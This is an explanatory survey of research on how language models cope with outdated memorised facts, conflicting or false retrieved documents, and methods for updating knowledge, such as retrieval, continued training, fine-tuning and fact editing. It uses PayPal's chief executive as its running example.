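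In *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), GPT-5.2 did not fully separate its own knowledge from the passage in the prompt, whichever one it was told to use. When told to rely only on its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with that knowledge and 33.7% if a plausible passage contradicted it. When told to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower if an implausible passage contradicted its knowledge than if the passage agreed.

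The same bias can affect tests of these systems, because many of the tests use a language model to mark the answers. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes marked an answer wrong because it conflicted with the model's own knowledge, even though it matched the answer key. A marking model with an old training cutoff might reject "Enrique Lores" for the same reason.

### When the old answer is already in the conversation

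A chatbot may give the stale answer before it searches, and that answer then stays in its input. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested this with four open-weight models and a public set of difficult questions. They collected each model's wrong answers, put them back into the conversation, and supplied passages that contained the right answer.

A confident but wrong earlier answer ("The answer is …") changed accuracy by two points or less for three of the models, but it lowered the accuracy of the fourth, Nvidia's Nemotron, from 73.2% to 57.2%. Nemotron's accuracy fell to 40.3% when the wrong answer came from a user who was certain of it and asked for confirmation. The same message lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 94.9% to 82.4%, mostly because the model declined to answer more often, not because it agreed with the user.

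Asking "Alex Chriss is still running PayPal, isn't he?" could make some models more likely to give an outdated answer, even when the announcement has been retrieved.

### Asking the question again

In a search loop, the retrieved pages are added after the user's question. Walters and colleagues tried repeating the full prompt after every page the model opened, using fact-sheet checks in which the model has to find the one outdated line among several true ones. One sheet covers how Bernardo Silva passes the ball, his French bulldog, his wedding and the club he has since left.

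With the prompt repeated, the models passed 41 of the 157 checks they had originally failed, or 26.1%. The rate ranged from 1 of 22 for gemma-4-31b to 4 of 7 for the same model with reasoning. The prompt was repeated only after a model opened a page, and Gemma rarely opened pages, which may be why it benefited so little without reasoning.

Repeating the question takes little compute, but the researchers reran only the failures. They didn't measure whether repeating the question would make correct answers wrong, or how many failures a second attempt without the repetition would have fixed.

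### Making the model open pages

A developer can force a model that stops at the snippets to read further. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) describes a "read-first" rule for an agent that searches scientific papers. The agent must look inside one of the papers it found, if any remain unread, before it can search again or answer. It made 27.4% more searches inside papers under this rule than with ordinary keyword search. But it looked inside the paper it needed on only 199 questions, up from 191, so most of the extra reading was of other papers.

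*Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) found a similar problem when it tested GPT-5.4 with three commercial search services on 100 hard questions. The model opened pages on 65–81% of the questions, depending on the service, but got only 25 or 26 right. The search results contained enough evidence for the correct answer on 30 questions with one service and 16 with each of the others. The model opened a page whose listing contained that evidence on only three questions per service, although it could have answered some of the others from the snippets.

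Better ranking doesn't guarantee that the model will open the right page. When Pagadala and colleagues put a page containing the answer at the top of the first list of results, their two search agents opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the input worked better, raising accuracy over ordinary search by 26 points for Nemotron and 57 points for Qwen3.5. These figures are rough because they rest on only about 25 questions per model.

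In 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage supplied, Nemotron also kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds, then returned no answer. When it had the same passages but no search tool, it answered 89% of the questions correctly.

Removing snippets to force a model to read whole pages is probably a mistake. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), agents without snippets were 2.9 to 6.8 points less accurate, because they had no snippets to help them decide which section to open.

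### Training a model to hold fewer facts

Another approach is to train the model to rely less on its memory when it has a passage. Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted answers to their training data, so that the model had to take the answer from the passage instead of recalling the original one. On questions whose answers also appeared in the training set, the memorisation ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%. But because this training teaches the model to rely on its passages, it would presumably also make the model easier to mislead.

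Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, went further and kept most facts out of training. They replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the training text with placeholders, so "Barack Obama was born in …" became something like "Person74 was born in …". Each name kept the same placeholder throughout a document but got an unrelated one in other documents. The model could therefore learn how sentences about people work, but not where Obama was born.

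The software makes the same substitution when the model is used. For the PayPal question, the model might receive an announcement that Person12 has become chief executive of Organization3. The model answers "Person12", and the software changes that back to "Enrique Lores". The weights contain no link between PayPal and Alex Chriss that could override the retrieved page.

Cohen and colleagues trained matching pairs of models, one on ordinary text and one on text with placeholders. These are the scores for a pair with 1.7 billion weights, each trained on 10 billion tokens:

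| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, without the passage | 24.7 | 1.1 |
| Natural Questions, with retrieved passages | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, with retrieved passages | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| Abstentions on Natural Questions | 11% | 19% |

The knowledgeless model had lost nearly all its closed-book recall but used retrieved text better than the ordinary model did. When it could choose whether to search, it searched on 56% of Natural Questions items, compared with 41% for the ordinary model, and gave fewer unsupported answers.

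The method has to be used from the start of training. When the researchers took an ordinary model and continued its training on text with placeholders, its closed-book score fell only from 34.1 to 28.5. A model trained on such text throughout scored 2.9. A company therefore couldn't easily convert a model it already has.

The models were also small by current standards, with at most 3 billion weights and 20 billion tokens of training text. The team trained them further on each test before measuring them. The software missed an estimated 10–13% of names and left dates and numbers unchanged. Cohen and colleagues expect a knowledgeless model to do worse than an ordinary one when retrieval fails, because it has little stored knowledge to use instead.

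Replacing names with placeholders wasn't tested on facts that had changed. It should at least stop the model from adding an old name from memory to a page that doesn't contain one. But if the retriever returns only an old interview with Alex Chriss, the model will pick out the placeholder for his name, and the software will turn it back into "Alex Chriss".

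## How does a model choose between retrieved documents that disagree?

Even a model with no memory of Alex Chriss has to choose when a search returns both an old interview with him as PayPal's chief executive and the announcement of Enrique Lores's appointment. The obvious rule is to believe the newest page, which works for PayPal. It would also do well on two older tests of this problem: HoH, which is made from Wikipedia's edits, and LongSeal, which supplies long documents with hard questions. Hu and colleagues compared the dates of the documents in both tests and found that nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one.

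### When the newest page is wrong

One of the examples that Hu and colleagues give concerns the record number of Grammy wins for Album of the Year. Pages from before February 2024 have Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea tied on four, which is out of date. But a page from 2026 can also mislead:

- It may answer a slightly different question. A page naming Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins is correct, but the question also covers engineers.
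- It may reprint old news. A site can put the tie between Coyne and Ghenea under a 2026 date.
- It may be false, like an invented report that John Hanes has six wins.

The same could happen with PayPal. A profile of the head of Venmo, a payment app PayPal owns, might be months newer than the announcement about Lores and contain a different name.

Chatbots commonly give answers that match the pages they retrieved but address a related question instead of the one asked. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 questions about each day's BBC news to six chatbots over two weeks in February. A BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots found English pages that put the share at 10–12% and answered with that. In other cases they gave a figure for crude oil imports when the question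 was about all imports, or counted only the men in a cricket competition.

The date on a page is also weak evidence of how old its text is. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues told search engines to return only pages from before a certain day. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one result contained major information from after that day. The reverse problem is old news under a new date, and it is unclear how often that misleads assistants on the live web.

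### What a good answer does with a disagreement

Documents can disagree for reasons other than age. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions with about nine Google results each. Trained annotators sorted the questions by the kind of disagreement they found in the results.

| Kind | Example | Questions | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | 161 | One direct answer |
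| Complementary answers | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | 115 | Combine them |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | 115 | Describe the debate neutrally |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | 62 | Give the latest answer |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | 5 | Ignore the false source |

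Picking the newest page is the right policy for only one of these rows. (The researchers chose questions that were likely to cause conflicts, so the counts don't show how common each kind is in ordinary searches.)

Some conflicts disappear when the model has the full page. Google's snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the release of the first cars. A model that sees only the snippets may therefore have to choose between answers that don't conflict.

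The models, from 2025 and earlier, identified the kind of disagreement correctly 53–65% of the time. With an ordinary prompt, 59–68% of their responses took the appropriate form. Giving the models the annotators' label for the kind of disagreement raised that share by 24 percentage points on average, and having them work out the label first raised it by nine.

Working out the label first barely improved answers about outdated facts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in reasoning mode, it raised the score on conflicting opinions from 36.2% to 73.3%, but the score on questions with outdated or false sources rose only from 74.2% to 75.8%, which is one more question out of 67. Giving the model the annotators' own label raised that score only to 80.3%. When the model failed on outdated information, it often hedged by mentioning several possible answers.

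### Finding where an answer went wrong

A wrong answer doesn't reveal whether the model missed the right page or found it and believed another one. TREKTrace, a program that Hu and colleagues wrote, separates these cases by running the model again under controlled conditions. Suppose a model with search has answered "Alex Chriss":

1. The program checks whether the gold evidence, here the announcement about Lores, was among the pages the search returned. If not, a language model looks for the same fact on the other pages, since another site may have reported it.
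2. If none of the pages contains the fact, the language model judges the search queries. Sensible queries mean that the search engine failed, and poor ones mean that the model searched for the wrong thing.
3. The program reruns the original model with only the gold evidence. If the answer is still wrong, the model has misread the evidence, which the researchers call an interpretation error.
4. If the answer is now right, the program reruns the model with the gold evidence and everything the original search returned. If the model goes back to a wrong answer, the other pages distracted it.

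The program does the reruns even when the search failed, so it can record two causes for one wrong answer. If no test finds a fault, it attributes the original error to chance.

Hu and colleagues ran TREKTrace on the failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate models on TREKBench-Wild, after removing errors caused by a faulty answer key or the marking. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of failures involved an error after retrieval, and 27.8% involved a poor query or a failed search. For Gemini, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Distraction was the main problem, and interpretation errors became more common on harder questions.

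The percentages and significance tests are consistent with samples of only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. If those sample sizes are right, GPT-5.4 failed only after retrieval in 13 cases, only before or during retrieval in two, and at both stages in three. The difference between 13 and two is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but the exact percentages could easily change with more questions.

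Two doctoral students checked TREKTrace's verdicts on 94 failures. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two judges agree on 95% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.90. The students and TREKTrace reached 0.93, but the students could see the program's verdicts and evidence, which may have raised the figure. In the few disagreements, TREKTrace had reported a failed search although another retrieved page contained the fact, so it slightly overstates retrieval failures.

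### Is the main problem finding the evidence or using it?

These results conflict with those of Kale, who attributed most errors on changed facts to badly worded queries and poor sources. Suzgun and colleagues also attributed 71.5% of their chatbots' 1,497 errors to retrieval that found nothing useful or found a page with different details. They attributed only 1.8% to mixed-up or outdated times.

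| | Hu and colleagues | Kale | Suzgun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 144, many needing several steps | 288 about a single changed fact | 2,100 about details in that day's news |
| Searching | Repeated | At most two searches | Each chatbot's own tool |
| Systems | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Two GPT-5 models, two Claude models | Six, including GPT-4o mini |
| Causes per error | One or two | One | One |
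| Errors in finding evidence | 23–28% | 84–89% | 71.5% |

(Kale's range again leaves out GPT-5.)

Part of the gap comes from how the studies label errors. If a poor query returns only old pages, Kale records only a query error. TREKTrace then supplies the right page and may record a distraction as well. Kale also notes that the built-in search tools don't reveal their full list of results. If the right page was on that list but the model used another one, the error could have looked like a problem with the sources. But labelling can't explain the whole gap, because even TREKTrace found that GPT-5.4's searches had failed in only about a quarter of cases.

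The questions probably matter more. Kale's questions need only one fact, and a limit of two searches leaves little room to recover from a bad query. The BBC questions ask for details that may appear in only a few articles, so finding them is the hard part, almost by design. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could keep searching until they had the evidence for a multi-step question, but they also collected many pages that contradicted it.

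The mix of models matters too. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69% of the BBC questions right, so it accounts for roughly 43% of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified. They classified the errors by a vote of three language models, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of them.

No one has run the same questions through both kinds of analysis, so we can only guess how much each difference contributes. The question of who runs PayPal is much like Kale's, and a better query or source would probably improve the answer more than better reasoning about conflicts. Comparing several companies is closer to the situation Hu and colleagues studied.

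### Answer keys that go out of date

Change over time caused 86% of the mistakes that Hu and colleagues found in their answer key. For most of the mistakes, the correct answer had since changed. For another 10% of all the mistakes, the page listed as evidence no longer supported the answer.

A benchmark with a fixed answer key goes out of date much as a closed-book model does. A system's score can fall from one year to the next even if the system doesn't change, so a difference between a 2025 score and a 2026 score may reflect the age of the key as well as the quality of the systems. An automatic search for the causes of errors would also treat correct answers as errors where the key is out of date.

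Adding a date to the question helps only if the date is precise. Hu and colleagues told the models to answer most questions as of a particular year, and to use the end of that year if the exact time mattered. Under that rule, an answer key from June 2025 would be wrong if the answer changed that October.

Kale supplies a script that looks up the answers again and releases each set as a dated version. This keeps the answer key current, but scores from two versions come from different tests. The alternative is to freeze the documents along with the questions, so that the answers stay correct for the documents the model receives.

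### Which pages mislead a model

In TREKBench-Ctrl, Hu and colleagues reuse the 144 questions but give the model fixed documents instead of letting it search. Each prompt contains the gold evidence and up to 20 distractors, about 40,000 to 64,000 tokens in all. Some distractors are real pages that are outdated or answer a slightly different question, and the researchers preferred pages newer than the gold evidence.

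The researchers made the redated pages by giving old documents new dates. To make the false pages, they had a language model change as little of the gold evidence as possible so that it supported a wrong answer. Both kinds carried invented web addresses with names such as "totally real news".

| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Gold evidence alone | 70.8% | 70.1% |
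| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| With outdated pages and pages on a different question | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| With redated and false pages as well | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated pages lowered the scores of GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen by about six points each. Redated and false pages lowered both scores sharply, and pages on a different question hurt GPT-5.4-mini more than Qwen. A test whose only distractors are outdated pages therefore makes the problem look much easier than it is.

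The number of distractors mattered less than their kind. On the 64 hardest questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored between 57.8% and 62.5% whether the prompt contained 5, 10, 15 or 20 outdated pages. Moving the gold evidence to the beginning, middle or end of the prompt also made no significant difference, although passage order had affected older models on HoH.

The models got about 30% of the questions wrong even when given only the gold evidence. Some of those errors are misreadings, but Hu and colleagues kept the original answer key, so others may come from mistakes in the key.

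The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret because, without the web addresses, a careful person might have no good reason to prefer the true page. A false page is almost a copy of the gold evidence, with the same date, and several false pages can support the same wrong answer. Two annotators identified the correct answer to all 30 questions they checked, but Hu and colleagues accept that other questions may have become impossible to answer.

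### Dates and web addresses as clues

Hu and colleagues tested what the models relied on by swapping labels between documents without changing the text. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points when they swapped the dates of the gold evidence and the outdated pages, and by 23.6 points when they swapped the web addresses of the gold evidence and the planted pages. They conclude that models judge evidence more by surface signals than by content.

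Relying on web addresses is partly sensible, since people also trust a known news site over one called "totally real news". An established site's address is hard to fake, whereas anyone who runs a site can change the date on a page. The models may have relied on dates partly because the standard prompt told them to find the most recent relevant value and to use the documents' dates to order the values. The prompt also didn't mention that a document might be false.

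Hu and colleagues then tried to remove bad pages before the model answered. One method reranked the pages with an age penalty much like the one in HoH's search engine, then gave the model the ten highest-scoring pages. The penalty left a three-year-old page with about 0.2% of its relevance score, but the same page would keep about 99.5% if someone changed its date to last month. Reranking did slightly worse than giving GPT-5.4-mini every page in all four tests with distractors.

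In the other method, filtering, the model first read all the documents and listed the ones to keep, leaving out any that were irrelevant, superseded or untrustworthy. It then answered from those it kept. With planted pages, filtering raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% when addresses were visible and from 34.0% to 43.1% when they were hidden. Qwen's gains were similar.

Filtering didn't help on real pages without planted ones. On the mixture of outdated pages and pages on a different question, GPT-5.4-mini scored 52.8% with filtering and 55.6% without it. Only the filtering prompt warned about untrustworthy information, so the gain with planted pages may come from the warning and not from the extra step. Adding the same warning to the ordinary prompt would test this. Results for a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, are unclear because the paper gives its accuracy with filtering and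 planted pages as 19.8% in one place and 41.4% in another.

### False pages on the live web

In August 2025, researchers asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The story was invented and came from the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that exist to flood the internet with disinformation. Six of the chatbots repeated it as fact, according to The Decoder, and Perplexity cited social media posts as credible sources for it.

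In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that were spreading online, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. Good results on one audit don't guarantee good results on the next. In May 2025, Claude gave false information in response to only 3 of 45 prompts about claims from the Pravda network, but in a 2026 audit, NewsGuard found that it vouched for a fabricated report in the French magazine *Le Point* and repeated claims from Iranian state-affiliated or pro-Iran sources.

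These audits seem to contradict Cattan and colleagues, whose annotators found misinformation in the search results for only 5 of 458 questions. The results probably differ because the questions do. NewsGuard picks claims that it knows to be false and in circulation, so its rates are a poor guide to ordinary questions. When someone invents a quotation, the people spreading it may be almost the only ones who have written about it, so a search returns mostly their pages.

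Counting how many pages agree would work well against a false report about PayPal's chief executive, because the company's own site and the business press would contradict it, but it would work badly against a network of 150 sites that publish the same false story.

### Favouring one document while the answer is being written

Contrastive decoding, another remedy, changes how the model picks each word rather than changing the documents. It compares the model's scores for the next word under different inputs and boosts the words that score higher under one of them. Earlier versions compared scores with and without the retrieved documents, which helps when the model's training knowledge is outdated but not when the documents disagree with each other.

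Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compare the documents with one another instead. They first ask the model whether each document contains enough information to answer the question, and measure how strongly it favours "yes" over "no". At each step of the answer, they add a second number, which is higher when the document points clearly to one next word. The sum is the document's confidence score. The next word then depends on this formula:

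score = score with all documents + ε × (score with the highest-confidence document alone − score with the lowest-confidence document alone)

Here ε is the gap between the highest and lowest confidence scores, up to a maximum of 1.

With invented numbers, the first word of the answer to the PayPal question might have these scores:

| Input | Confidence | "Alex" | "Enrique" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three documents | | 5.0 | 4.6 |
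| Announcement of Lores's appointment | 1.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Old article naming Chriss | 1.4 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Company profile naming nobody | 0.7 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Ordinary decoding would pick "Alex". With the new method, ε is 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8. The score for "Alex" becomes 5.0 + 0.8 × (2.0 − 4.0) = 3.4, and the score for "Enrique" becomes 4.6 + 0.8 × (6.0 − 1.0) = 8.6, so the model picks "Enrique", which begins the correct name.

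But if the old article had a confidence of 1.5 and the announcement 1.4, "Alex" would win by 6.6 to 4.6. The method doesn't favor the current document, because an old article that names a chief executive also contains enough information to answer the question. It should be better at suppressing documents without an answer than at telling current answers from outdated ones.

Li and colleagues tested the method on DRQA, a set of 568 questions about facts from synthetic company documents, so no model could know the answers from training. Each question came with one correct document and others that were outdated, false or irrelevant. The method raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 17.8% to 21.5% with five documents and from 10.6% to 13.0% with ten. These were the best results of any decoding method tested, but copying the answer from a random document would give about 20% accuracy with five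 documents and 10% with ten.

On four standard question sets, where the documents seldom conflict, the same model gained about a point or less. The method also takes a lot of computing, because the model has to process every document separately for each word it writes. Nearly all the benefit came from first asking whether a document contains enough information. With five documents, that step alone worked about as well, and it needs far less computing.

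Li and colleagues didn't give the models the documents' dates, although some documents mention dates in their text. This made DRQA a purer test of the method, but also harder than the task most real systems face, because a company usually knows when it wrote its files.

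## Could the model's weights be updated instead?

A model whose weights already favoured "Enrique Lores" would have no outdated memory to overcome, and it could answer the PayPal question without searching. Developers can get a new fact into the weights in four ways: train a new model from scratch, continue training the old one on recent text, fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples) with questions and answers, or edit only the fact that changed.

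### Training again from scratch

Retraining repeats the whole training process with newer text added to the collection. The model forgets little, because the old text is still there, and it tends to learn related facts together, because the same articles mention them. The drawback is that the developer must train on all the old text again, even to pick up a change as small as PayPal's new chief executive. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B originally trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and Google's much smaller Gemma 3 1B on about 2 trillion.

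### Continuing the training on new text

Continued training resumes the original training procedure from the finished weights, using text from after the cutoff. Öncel and colleagues did this to six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using educational web pages crawled up to June 2025. They needed only one machine with eight GPUs and 6 billion tokens, about 1/2,500 of the number used to train Llama 3.1 8B originally. Training on a broader, lower-quality set of 40 billion tokens did no better for two of the three models they compared and only slightly better for the third.

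The test used true/false and multiple-choice questions made from daily news. The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives each possible answer equal weight. On news from after the cutoff, five of the six models improved, and the average gain was 0.043. OLMo 2 7B gained the most, at 0.09, and Llama 3.2 1B got slightly worse. The scores were still modest afterwards. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, went from 0.484 to 0.540.

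Five of the six also improved on older news, which is surprising because training on new text usually makes a model forget some of the old. The likely reason is that only 30–40% of the web addresses in each new crawl were new, so the models were partly training again on pages from earlier crawls.

The averages hide a lot of movement in both directions. On true/false questions about post-cutoff news, OLMo 2 7B corrected 25.3% of all the answers and spoiled 13.1%, for a net gain of 12.2 points. Across 191 such comparisons, the team fitted this line, with both quantities as percentages of all questions:

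spoiled = 0.60 × corrected + 2.5

If training corrects 20% of the answers, it also turns about 14.5% from right to wrong, so accuracy rises by 5.5 points. If it corrects less than about 6%, accuracy falls. Some of these changes probably come from guessing. A model that guesses at random on true/false questions will, on a second attempt, change a quarter of its answers from wrong to right and another quarter from right to wrong, without learning or forgetting anything.

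Developers can limit how much the model forgets by mixing some of the original training text into the new text, which *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes as a simple method that often works. *When to Review* (2026) adds a schedule like a flashcard app's, repeating text sooner if the model predicts it badly.

Continued training on a small amount of text may teach a model almost nothing. Hu, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models*, trained older models on streams of about 1,700 news articles and found that ordinary training barely improved their answers to questions about those articles. The problem may be that training adjusts a model most for the words it finds surprising, which are often not the informative ones. In their example, "The UK Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak. Reports suggest …", a slightly outdated model already finds Sunak's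 name fairly plausible because he was a well-known politician. It can't predict that the next sentence will start with "Reports", so much of the adjustment goes into that unimportant word.

One study trained a small second model to weight each token during updates, and it gave the most weight to names and numbers. The main models learned more this way, but their accuracy on unrelated questions still declined as they trained on more of the stream of documents.

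### Fine-tuning on questions and answers

Training on question-answer pairs avoids this waste because it adjusts the weights to produce the answer. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared this method with continued training and retrieval. They collected Wikipedia's descriptions of 2024 events in the United States, cut them into 200-token passages, and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each write two multiple-choice questions per passage. The resulting 10,000-plus questions were meant to require combining several facts. The three models tested had cutoffs before 2024, and random guessing would score 25%.

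| Model | No update | Continued training on the articles | RAG | Fine-tuned on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Continued training added 4 to 7 points, and RAG more than doubled accuracy. Fine-tuning did best, but I would not treat its scores as a measure of how well weights store news. The fine-tuned models were trained on questions written by DeepSeek and tested on questions written by GPT-4. Both sets came from the same passages, so many test questions probably had a close match in the training set. These models also had an output layer built to choose among the options, and it may have learned how language models tend to write wrong answers. Fine-tuning also raised Mistral's accuracy from about 35% to about 80% on an older set of science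 questions, where no fact was new.

The comparison may flatter RAG as well. Each question came from a single passage, so a retriever that found that passage had found everything.

Fine-tuning requires continuing work that the table leaves out, since someone has to write questions for every fact that changes. Its gains also fade as updates accumulate. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, made 506,035 question–answer pairs from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024 and trained five open models on them in date order. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. This worked well for about the first 100,000 facts, but accuracy then declined, eventually to its starting level or below.

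Blending each newly trained set of added weights with the earlier set, instead of replacing the earlier set, largely prevented the decline. The blended version learned more slowly but overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 facts.

### Editing one fact at a time

Editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT find the weights that seem to matter most for a particular fact and calculate a change to them that produces the new answer. A developer supplies the fact in the form "PayPal, chief executive, Enrique Lores". A single edit takes little compute and is attractive because it should change nothing else.

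When Thede and colleagues applied ROME and MEMIT to Llama 2 7B, accuracy collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE, which keeps its edited weights separate from the originals, avoided the collapse, but its accuracy fell back to the unedited model's level over 10,000 edits. Wikidata had 101,550 changes in May 2024 after filtering, or about 136 an hour. At that rate, ROME's accuracy would have collapsed within a few hours.

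Newer methods hold up better. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) tested 8,000 edits in batches of 20. ROME and MEMIT scored below 50% on both the edited facts and rewordings of them, while the paper's own method did far better and took much less time. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) still describes methods that overfit to the exact wording of the edit and damage the model's general abilities. Its remedy includes replaying earlier edits, much as continued training replays old text.

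Editing one fact in a model's weights mostly doesn't update related facts. If an edit changes PayPal's chief executive to Lores, the answer to "Where did PayPal's chief executive go to university?" should change too. Thede and colleagues tested this with pairs of updated facts, such as that podcasts take their name from the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod, and then asked a question that needed both. RAG beat the editing methods on every measure but barely improved on these questions. Its retriever found both facts only 10% of the time, probably because the question never mentions the iPod, which links them.

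RAG's other scores in that study are inflated because its index contained the question–answer pairs themselves. RAG scored nearly perfectly when the test repeated a stored question word for word, but 78.6% when the question was rephrased.

### StreamingQA: an old generator with a new index

The experiment with the 2018 Wikipedia index showed that a RAG system can change its answers without any training, but not whether the generator needs updating too. *StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) examines that question using 11 million English news articles from 2007 to 2020, each with its publication date. Every test question has a date in 2020. Some ask about an article from the previous month, such as what Donald Trump called his plan to speed up a COVID-19 vaccine (Operation Warp Speed). Others ask about articles from any time since 2007. Annotators wrote about 8,800 of the questions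 and a language model generated about 28,000.

The team, mostly at DeepMind, prepared three versions of a generator with 448 million weights:

- The stale version trained on articles up to the end of 2019.
- The fine-tuned version was the stale one with continued training on 2020's articles, a month at a time.
- The retrained version started from nothing and trained on everything up to the end of 2020.

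They tested each one closed-book, then as the generator in a RAG system with the 2020 articles in its index. They did much the same with Fusion-in-Decoder, a later design whose generator draws on all the passages at once, although its "retrained" version started from an existing model. The scores below are for generated questions about recent news. F1 measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answers.

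| System | Stale generator | Fine-tuned monthly | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 0.185 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| RAG, updated index | 0.337 | 0.335 | 0.367 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, updated index | 0.565 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

Updating the index helped most. Fusion-in-Decoder with the stale generator scored 0.341 when its index was one quarter behind the question and 0.565 when the index was up to date. Fine-tuning the generator as well added only 0.017. For the RAG system, monthly fine-tuning added nothing and retraining added 0.03.

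Fine-tuning caused little forgetting. Closed-book accuracy on questions about the past fell from 0.154 to 0.144 once the model had been fine-tuned to nine months past the question's date.

Closed-book F1 was about 10 points higher on questions containing frequently mentioned names than on questions containing rare ones, presumably because the model had seen the frequent names so often in training. But the retriever's top result was correct about 5 points less often for frequent names, since hundreds of articles may mention a famous person and only one answers the question.

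Liška's team began each article with its publication date and each question with the date it was asked, then trained the retriever on the dated text. For recent questions, the median gap between the article it found and the right one fell from 1,101 days to 41, and the share of questions with the right passage in the top 20 rose from 43% to 57%. Unlike a date penalty, this lets the retriever learn how much age should matter. The dates didn't help with questions about the past, perhaps because a question asked in 2020 about "November 2008" contains two dates.

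Liška and colleagues say they did not address conflicts between old and new answers, such as how many seasons *Game of Thrones* has. A preliminary check suggests these conflicts are harder to handle. On generated questions about the past, Fusion-in-Decoder scored 0.435 when the answer was liable to change and 0.494 when it wasn't.

### Facts that change several times

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, tested whether a model's weights could be updated instead of using retrieval. They recorded 513 dated events from January 2024 to October 2025, including changes of chief executive, player transfers and new software versions. Each record has a subject, a relation, a value and a date. One series tracks the title of world's richest person, which passed from Elon Musk to Bernard Arnault, Jeff Bezos, Arnault, Musk, Larry Ellison for a day, and back to Musk.

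The table gives the share of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B, whose cutoff is December 2023. It covers 111 questions about events before 2024, 513 about one date, 218 that combine several dates and 59 that combine facts about different subjects.

| Method | Before 2024 | One date | Several dates | Several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46% | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| ROME | 11% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
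| MEMIT | 25% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| WISE | 47% | 11% | 2% | 2% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35% | 71% | 4% | 10% |
| RAG | 11% | 80% | 40% | 17% |
| RAG with repeated searches | 6% | 65% | 47% | 32% |
| Chronos (the study's own method) | 50% | 92% | 64% | 61% |

The model updated with LoRA learned most of the individual facts but could hardly combine them, the same weakness that showed up in the two-step Wikidata questions. It also lost 11 points on questions about the years before 2024.

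RAG fell from 46% to 11% on the older questions because the prompt restricted the model to the retrieved facts, and the store held nothing from before 2024. The model would presumably have kept most of its 46% if the prompt had let it use its memory.

Chronos gives the model that freedom. It works out which period the question covers and ranks each record like this:

score = 0.75 × similarity + 0.25 × e^(−gap ÷ 180)

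The gap is the number of days between the record's date and the period in question, or zero if the date falls inside it. Chronos then sorts the records into a timeline, asks the model to add older events from memory, and can search again for anything missing. When Liu and colleagues removed the step that adds events from memory, GPT-4o's score on the pre-2024 questions dropped from 64% to 6%.

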